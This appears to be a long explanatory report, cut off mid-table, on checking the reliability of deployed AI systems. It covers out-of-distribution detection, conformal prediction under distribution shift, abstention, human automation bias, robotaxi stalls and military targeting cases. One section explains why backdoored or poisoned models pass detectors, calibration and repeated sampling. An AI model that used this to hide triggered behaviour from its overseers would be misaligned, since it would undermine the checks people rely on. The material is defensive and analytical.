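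No kind of detector was best in every case. For colour charts unlike the lesions, methods based on internal activity averaged an AUROC of about 80 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for those based mainly on confidence. For green, purple or black ink, the confidence-based methods did better, averaging 71 per cent compared with 63 per cent. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also found that the best detector changed from one field to another, so a hospital cannot rely on a public benchmark alone to choose one. Gradual changes are especially hard to detect. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), detectors added to finished image models performed close to chance when the images had changed slightly, and most reached only 74 to 76 per cent on larger changes.

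Someone also has to choose a threshold for acting on a detector's score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a standard threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs. With a camera that takes ten images a second, that threshold would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average on an ordinary road.

More elaborate detectors can be too slow for driving. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a simple method checked 89 images a second, while the paper's full method checked between 0.85 and 1.48. A car at 50 km/h would travel 9 to 16 metres during one check by the full method. A reduced version checked 85 images a second, but its detection was somewhat weaker.

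### Disagreement and repeated sampling

Developers can also train several models on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and compare their answers. Where the data don't determine the answer, the models may give different ones. If five models put the probability of a tumour at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the average is 0.68, and the wide range is a sign that the prediction may be unreliable. The first model's 0.95 alone would not have shown this. Five models need five times as much computing as one, but take little longer if they run in parallel.

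But models trained on the same data can make the same error. Sun's five models trained without strong cyclones all showed Hurricane Lee weakening at first, so a forecaster comparing them would have found no disagreement about whether it would strengthen.

A single language model can be checked against itself, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. Software can ask the same question ten times and count how many answers have the same meaning. This takes ten times as much computing, and more time if the answers cannot be generated in parallel. If the model is equally likely to give any of four answers, all ten will agree only about once in 260,000 attempts. The check works much less well against a false claim that the model has learned firmly, for example from planted medical articles. If the model makes the claim 95 per cent of the time, all ten answers will repeat it in about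 60 per cent of attempts.

Asking the model how sure it is takes only a few extra words. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models' stated confidence was an unreliable guide, though other work found that fine-tuning could improve it.

### Conformal prediction

None of these numbers tells a user where to draw the line between answers to trust and answers to doubt. Conformal prediction draws it using labelled examples kept out of training, and returns a set of possible answers instead of one. To make sets that miss the right answer no more than 10 per cent of the time, a hospital with 99 such calibration cases would do the following:

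1. Run the model on each case and calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the cut-off, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, n is the number of cases and α is the error allowance. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible answer would have if it were correct, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

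If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A scan that the model rates as 55 per cent pneumonia, 35 per cent COVID-19 and 10 per cent healthy gets the set "pneumonia or COVID-19". A scan that it rates as 96 per cent pneumonia gets only "pneumonia".

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case is drawn in the same way as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the correct answer. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets will then be larger. Once the cut-off is known, each new case needs only a few comparisons.

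The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as patients. Coverage at a particular hospital is the share of its prediction sets that contain the right answer. With only 99 calibration cases, it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around that average.

#### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

This assumption is called exchangeability, and distribution shift breaks it. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) explains that after a shift, the scores of new cases may tend to be larger than those used to set the cut-off. If a new scanner produces images on which the correct answer scores 0.7 or less only 60 per cent of the time, the sets will contain the correct answer 60 per cent of the time, but the software will still label them as 90 per cent sets.

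Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured this on eight business tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the first months of the pandemic, and tested them on records from after July. The target was 90 per cent throughout. The table shows the average results of 50 training runs for five of the tasks.

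| What the model predicted | Coverage, early pandemic | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |

In the worst tasks, the sets shrank as coverage fell sharply. A small set normally indicates certainty, so users would have had more reason to trust the output just as it became wrong.

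Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which would fail. How heavily a model relied on a single input was a better predictor. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the rank correlation between this reliance and the loss of coverage was 0.85. Two of the three models that failed worst relied mainly on a document number, and the training and test records shared only about 2 per cent of those numbers. Developers can check for such dependence before deploying the system, though Lee found that the check worked for models built from sequences of decision trees and much less well for neural networks.

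#### What the newer variants recover

If only the mix of cases has changed, weighting can restore the guarantee. Suppose 20 per cent of the calibration patients were over 65, but 60 per cent of current patients are. Each older patient's score gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each younger patient's score gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The cut-off moves to the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90 per cent of the total, which includes the new patient's own weight. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states that the weights must be known and the relationship between inputs and answers must be unchanged. If the calibration set contained nobody over 65, weighting could not correct for their absence.

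*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that weights are hard to estimate when the shift is severe. Its method learns them from a few new cases without labels, which a hospital could collect far sooner than confirmed diagnoses. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) surveys other variants, which are designed for changes in how common each answer is or for the worst shift within a chosen range.

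Adaptive conformal inference needs no description of the shift. After each case, it adjusts the error allowance:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − errₜ)

Here err is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly the allowance changes. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the allowance from 0.1 to 0.091, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it to 0.101. With 99 calibration cases, eleven misses in a row would make the set include every possible answer.

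In Lee's experiments, this method raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points in the three worst tasks. But the sets for the sales group grew to between 74 and 89 per cent of the 459 possible answers, which made them nearly useless. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each decision. A warehouse may have it within days, but a missile-warning centre cannot wait for eleven misses.

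Weighting cannot correct for the influence of other models' messages on a language model's answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied models that read such messages before answering. The messages can change a model's answer while the question stays the same, so weights based on the question all equal 1 and have no effect. An attacker who controls the messages can also change them after seeing the defence.

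### Why bias and backdoors look normal

Bias can pass all these checks when the affected cases are common and the model's errors are consistent. If a model is trained on records in which women were prescribed fewer opioids, a new female patient resembles thousands of women in those records, so her distance from the training data is small. Other models trained on the same records learn the same pattern, so their outputs agree. If the calibration set comes from the same hospital, its "correct" answers contain the same bias, and the conformal guarantee covers the biased answers.

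Even when every label is right, the coverage guarantee can hide unequal errors between groups, just as an overall error rate can. If coverage is 92 per cent for a group with 95 per cent of the patients and 52 per cent for everyone else, the average is still 90 per cent. A hospital can calibrate each group separately, but it has to know which groups to separate and have enough labelled cases from the small group.

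Backdoors are hard to detect for a related reason. The poisoned examples are part of the training data, so an input with the trigger may look familiar to a detector that uses those data as its reference. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a similar problem caused by a benchmark error. The documents meant to be unfamiliar belonged to a class that was also in the detector's reference data. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 after the researchers removed that class from the reference data.

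The model is also likely to give the attacker's answer with high confidence, because training rewarded that answer whenever the trigger appeared. Calibration would not reveal this. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower average coverage by at most 0.01 percentage points. Repeated sampling is more likely to catch a backdoor that works only some of the time, such as the one in Hu's largest agent. Software could request several commands and compare them before running any, but it would still miss the backdoor on requests that trigger it nearly every time.

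Shortcuts can also make confidence scores misleading. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictions on medical images with unfamiliar marks were as confident as those on ordinary images. Confidence scores are worst at catching marks that happen to be associated with one diagnosis.

### Language models that decline to answer

Declining to answer, which researchers call abstention, is a separate skill from answering correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had false premises, while others left out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details, the models almost never declined when they should have.

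Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Two reasoning models declined 24 per cent less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, often after inventing the missing information. Instructing the models to watch for unanswerable questions helped but did not solve the problem.

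Those models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Newer ones do better on at least one related test, AA-Omniscience, which scores factual knowledge and hallucination together from −100 to +100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 points. Gaps in its knowledge probably account for most of the lost points, since Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that it hallucinated only 4.2 per cent of the time. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra first and second for accuracy on the same test, but accuracy alone does not show how often a model declines when it should. The test also differs from the question about the dog, where the model may know the dose per kilogram but still has to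 notice that the weight is missing.

A refusal without an explanation may not help much in an emergency. *EARS* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, argues that an agent that stops should also report why it stopped and what the coordinating system can do next. The reason matters because someone can supply a patient's missing weight in seconds, but an illness not covered in the model's training requires another source.

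### The price of asking for help

Every threshold for abstention involves a trade-off between errors and unanswered cases. For example, a calibrated model reading 1,000 scans might be 99 per cent confident about 700, 85 per cent confident about 200 and 60 per cent confident about 100.

| Rule | Scans answered | Expected errors | Scans passed to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 77 | 0 |
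| Pass on scans below 80% confidence | 900 | 37 | 100 |
| Pass on scans below 90% confidence | 700 | 7 | 300 |

Referring the first 100 cases avoids 40 of the model's errors, and referring the next 200 avoids only 30. If E is the loss from an error and R is the loss from a referral, the system should refer a case when (1 − p)E is greater than R, where p is its confidence. If E is ten times R, it should refer cases where its confidence is below 90 per cent.

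This rule works only if a fallback exists. A weather service can use a physics-based forecast when a storm exceeds anything in the AI model's training data. But if a missile-warning system does not classify an alarm, people must make the same decision in less time. The rule also treats the burden of a referral as fixed, but that burden grows when many systems refer cases at once.

A hypothetical fleet of 800 driverless cars has remote staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally each car has a 1 per cent chance of needing help in any minute, so about eight requests arrive a minute and the staff easily keep up. If an unusual event raises the chance to 5 per cent, 40 requests arrive in the first minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are waiting and the 400 still moving make 20 requests a minute. Half the fleet is then stationary,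 and each car waits 20 minutes for an answer.

#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, then waited for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

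In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) wrote that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. In its summary of a public hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

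The city's account is more critical. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo states in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but at 2:20 pm firefighters arriving at the burning substation already had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records.

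There is little sign that faulty training data caused the stoppages. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The cars usually recognised the dark signals, and it was reasonable for any one of them to ask for confirmation, but hundreds of cars depended on the same staff. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that stalled robotaxis also blocked one another, and that a company that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear them in the right order. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it had for each car.

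Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. The cars get the missing context as operational data, so they need fewer confirmations and Waymo does not have to retrain a model first. California also adopted rules in April 2026 that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

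Knowing about power cuts does not help with other kinds of disruption. On 4 July 2026, robotaxis stalled among the crowds at San Francisco's fireworks despite advance planning and a restricted zone. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks could not get through the traffic and that removing some of the cars took three to four hours.

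## What human operators can catch under time pressure

Referring a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person can catch the system's error in the time available. When a decision is due within minutes, nobody can inspect the training data, but a person can often check the output against other evidence. A doctor can look at the X-ray and examine the patient, and an intelligence analyst can compare a listed target with a recent satellite image. Such checks can show that an answer is wrong even if the cause of the error remains unknown.

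Checks work only if operators perform them and then trust the results over the machine's output. Several experiments have measured what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

### A biased model and its explanations

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice when a model has learned a shortcut. The 457 participants were US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases had no model prediction, three had predictions from a sound model and three had predictions from a deliberately biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased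 AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

Half the clinicians also received an explanation with each prediction, a heat map over the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the model. With the sound model, the map highlighted relevant parts of the lungs, but with the age-based model it highlighted bones, whose density is a sign of age. In principle, such a map could reveal a shortcut within seconds, from a single case and without access to the training data.

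| Prediction shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without a model |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial does not rule out a benefit of up to 7 points, but even on the most favourable reading of the data, clinicians who saw the biased model with its heat map did about 5 points worse than clinicians without a model.

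The participants had the evidence they needed to reject the bad advice, since they did better with similar evidence when there was no prediction. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone still has to work out that the model is using bone density to estimate age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

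A hospital might keep such a system because its overall results could improve even while its oldest patients received worse diagnoses. From these figures, if a share x of the system's predictions were biased in this way, showing predictions with heat maps would raise average accuracy as long as 4.4(1 − x) exceeded 9.1x, which is true when x is below about one third.

Experience gives operators some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 and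 45.5 per cent correctly. A model with a coverage gap could build trust in the same way, by being right about common cases before an unfamiliar one comes up.

### Experiments that varied the time

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared hurried and unhurried readers, a comparison that neither of these earlier results depended on. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

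The model's mistakes were genuine. The researchers had trained it on one of the study's three image collections, and it made large errors on about half the test images. They attributed these errors to distribution shift.

One kind of DNA test requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues therefore recorded automation bias when an expert's first-round estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent but the second-round estimate was on the wrong side, like the model's. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as 19 occurred under the countdown and 19 without it.

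It did make the experts rely more on the model. Write I for an expert's first estimate, A for the model's and F for the expert's final one. The researchers measured reliance as

r = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who first said 20 per cent, saw the model's estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would have a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the cases of automation bias, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That difference could be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and they varied widely.

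The 7 per cent figure may include some experts who changed sides only because they judge the same image differently on different days, since no group repeated the task without the model. But the rate must have been higher among the model's wrong outputs, because the 560 estimates include images on which the model was right and could not mislead anyone.

The model also helped less than the average error suggests. It made the experts' percentages more accurate overall, but they crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with it 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same data, found that the model's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. More experienced participants relied on the model less.

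#### Who answers first

A longer decision window does not always lead to better checking, because people tend to stay close to whichever answer they start with. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments with non-experts that had seemingly contradictory results. When Rastogi and colleagues showed participants a prediction at the start, extra time helped them move away from wrong predictions. When Cao and colleagues had participants answer before seeing advice, extra time made them more likely to accept it. In both experiments, hurried people stuck to the first answer, which was the machine's in the first and their own in the second.

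*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found a similar effect in a longer task. In the study, 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision based on a set of documents of varying reliability. Some could use a language model from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. People who had the model from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but people who started without it did better when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes did little to help those who had used the model from the start.

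This is a reason to have operators record their own judgement before they see the system's, but doing so takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which, under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than those who made their own judgement first, and about as accurately. A doctor with ten minutes would have time to make an independent judgement first, but a driver with two seconds would not.

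#### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The largest experiment on a military task cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of task difficulty. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. Most participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. They were more likely to change it in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from the algorithm. But the rounds differed in both how much of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit (ten or seven seconds).

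The predicted chance that people would change their answer to follow the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Brief training could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

However, changing an answer is not always a sign of bias. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5. People who do barely better than chance have good reason to accept advice from a system described as extensively tested. Participants switched in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice. Since a random half of the advice was wrong, it would have contradicted them about half the time, so they switched in nearly half of all disagreements.

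Trained crews can make the same mistake. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence units killed three people after errors in the missile system's automated tracking and identification. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models add a new difficulty because they can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

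One group of doctors received the original recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so extreme haste cannot explain the result.

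*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a later trial of a possible remedy, in which 72 trained doctors reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The colours give a hurried doctor a reason to check again, but they would fail if the rating models had learned the same false claim.

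Doctors can also check a model's sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered alone, then could revise after seeing an assistant's answer and its citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They corrected 110 errors and introduced 23 new ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

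The new errors were much more common when a citation seemed to support the assistant. When a doctor was right and the assistant wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases without such a citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one. Relying on citations was still sensible on average, because the assistant was right about 93 per cent of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 66 per cent when they did not. The doctors judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously.

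Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 emergency and surgical staff 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The staff made more correct decisions with summarised information and a recommendation than with no support, even though some recommendations were wrong. Summarised information alone brought no significant improvement. Advice that is usually right can therefore help people under a deadline even if it is occasionally wrong.

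| Experiment | Time available | Did the researchers vary time by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | No comparison of time limits | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten-second countdown or none | Yes |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 10 or 7 seconds | No; visibility also varied |
| Zhi and colleagues | 10 or 30 minutes | Yes |
| Trial in Pakistan | 75 minutes for six cases | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | No comparison of time limits | No |
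| Mastrianni and colleagues | Limited in every case | No |

Several of these experiments gave participants wrong advice in a third to a half of cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Frequent errors may have made participants suspicious, in which case doctors using a more reliable system would catch fewer of its mistakes. But participants also knew that no patient would suffer, and might have checked more carefully on a real ward.

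### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry, based on anonymous interviews with officials who took part in it. The fault they describe was an outdated entry in a target database, which is operational data. No published account traces the strike to a model's training data, but the case still shows what happens to human checks when a military has to approve many targets quickly.

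Reported death tolls range from 150 to 180. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, quote Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva as saying that 150 students had died. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gives 165, and *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported in March that Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180 and that the US government had not confirmed any toll.

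#### The outdated entry and the missed warnings

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because of that earlier use, although satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, the images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Stewart and Ali report that the school also had a website. The New York Times (2026) notes that it is unclear exactly when the school opened.

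The Los Angeles Times cites a Bloomberg report that an analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Anyone who later looked up the site in the main database would have found the old classification without the analyst's note.

There may also have been more general warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report based on three sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

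Someone could have corrected the entry without any retraining by comparing it with a recent image and changing it. The Pentagon had years to do this. That time shrank in the last days of February, when the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This was not the time spent on each target, because planners prepared the list beforehand and many people worked on it at once. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand had shortened the final review.

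There were also fewer people to carry out checks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command, which ran the attack, had one person left on its team of ten. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about the target.

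#### What is known about the role of AI

Officials attribute the strike to human errors and decisions, including some staff members' overreliance on AI. Central Command used Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data sources and helps coordinate operations. Staff entered the school's site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven reduced the time needed to work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

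According to the officials, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality.

These accounts support the claim that some people trusted the system to make a check it was not making, but they do not establish that a trained model chose the school or that any model misread an image of it. A model given the classification "Revolutionary Guard facility" and no contradicting information could have worked as intended and still recommended the site. It is also unknown whether staff would have caught the error if they had prepared the list without Maven, since the wrong entry had remained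 for years in a database that people maintained.

#### The unfinished inquiry

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried a Washington Post report that day, described the probable cause as an intelligence error on the target list. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command.

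In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate assessment of the strike. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives details of that report. The first two phases confirmed American responsibility within a week, but the Pentagon never authorised the third, which was meant to identify the causes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had supplied the outdated label, usually conducts this phase, so it would have examined how its own label came to be used.

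By 21 September, the formal investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the Pentagon had not released its report or publicly accepted responsibility. A few days earlier, a UN fact-finding mission had concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar argument about precautions.

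### More time for checking or more targets to check

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it leaves people more time for judgement. Software can gather images, reports and maps in minutes, so analysts can spend their time scrutinising a target instead of assembling its file. It can also check every entry the same way, however tired the staff are. A person familiar with the work said that after Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. People also made fatal mistakes before Maven became so central to American operations. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

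Critics reply that commanders will use the saved time to attack more targets. A hypothetical staff with 600 working hours shows how much depends on this choice. Without software, they need two and a half hours to assemble each file and half an hour to check it, so they can process 200 targets. Suppose software cuts assembly to five minutes.

| Targets on the list | Assembly time per target | Checking time per target |
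|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 200 | 5 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 2,000 | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |

With 200 targets, the supporters are right, because each check can take nearly six times as long. With 1,000, each check is about as long as before, but the number of mistakes still rises. If half an hour of checking leaves one target in 100 wrong, a list of 200 contains two wrong targets and a list of 1,000 contains ten. With 2,000, there are more targets and less time to check each one.

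The software allows any of these outcomes, and commanders choose among them when they set the number of targets and reviewers. In the preparations for the attack on Iran, their choices fit the critics' account, since the target list was long, the deadline was short and the civilian-harm staff was much smaller. This is evidence from one operation, and another commander could keep the list short.

#### The dispute over Lavender

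The best-known allegation that human review became a formality concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a machine-learning system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They said the army approved wide use of these lists after it checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

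The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 working hours, which a small team could finish in days. But confirming that someone is a man would not catch any man marked by mistake. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours.

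One source also told Abraham that the term "Hamas operative" had been applied loosely in the training data and covered civil defence workers. This would be a labelling fault that an officer looking at a name for 20 seconds could not detect. The accuracy check might have missed it too, because checkers using the same loose definition would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

The two sides disagree about both what Lavender is and how the army used it, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. Reviews can be very short even when a rule requires independent examination, so the military's statement does not settle how carefully officers checked. The accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how every unit worked either. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and what share they rejected would be much better evidence, but the military has not published any.

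## Repairing a deployed model without full retraining

A reviewer who catches a wrong output prevents one mistake, but the model will repeat it in the next similar case. Retraining may take months, so developers also use quicker repairs. The quickest restrict what the system does and leave its weights unchanged, while others change the weights without retraining the model from scratch.

### What each repair can change

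The table lists the repairs roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Repair | What it requires | What it can do | What it may leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
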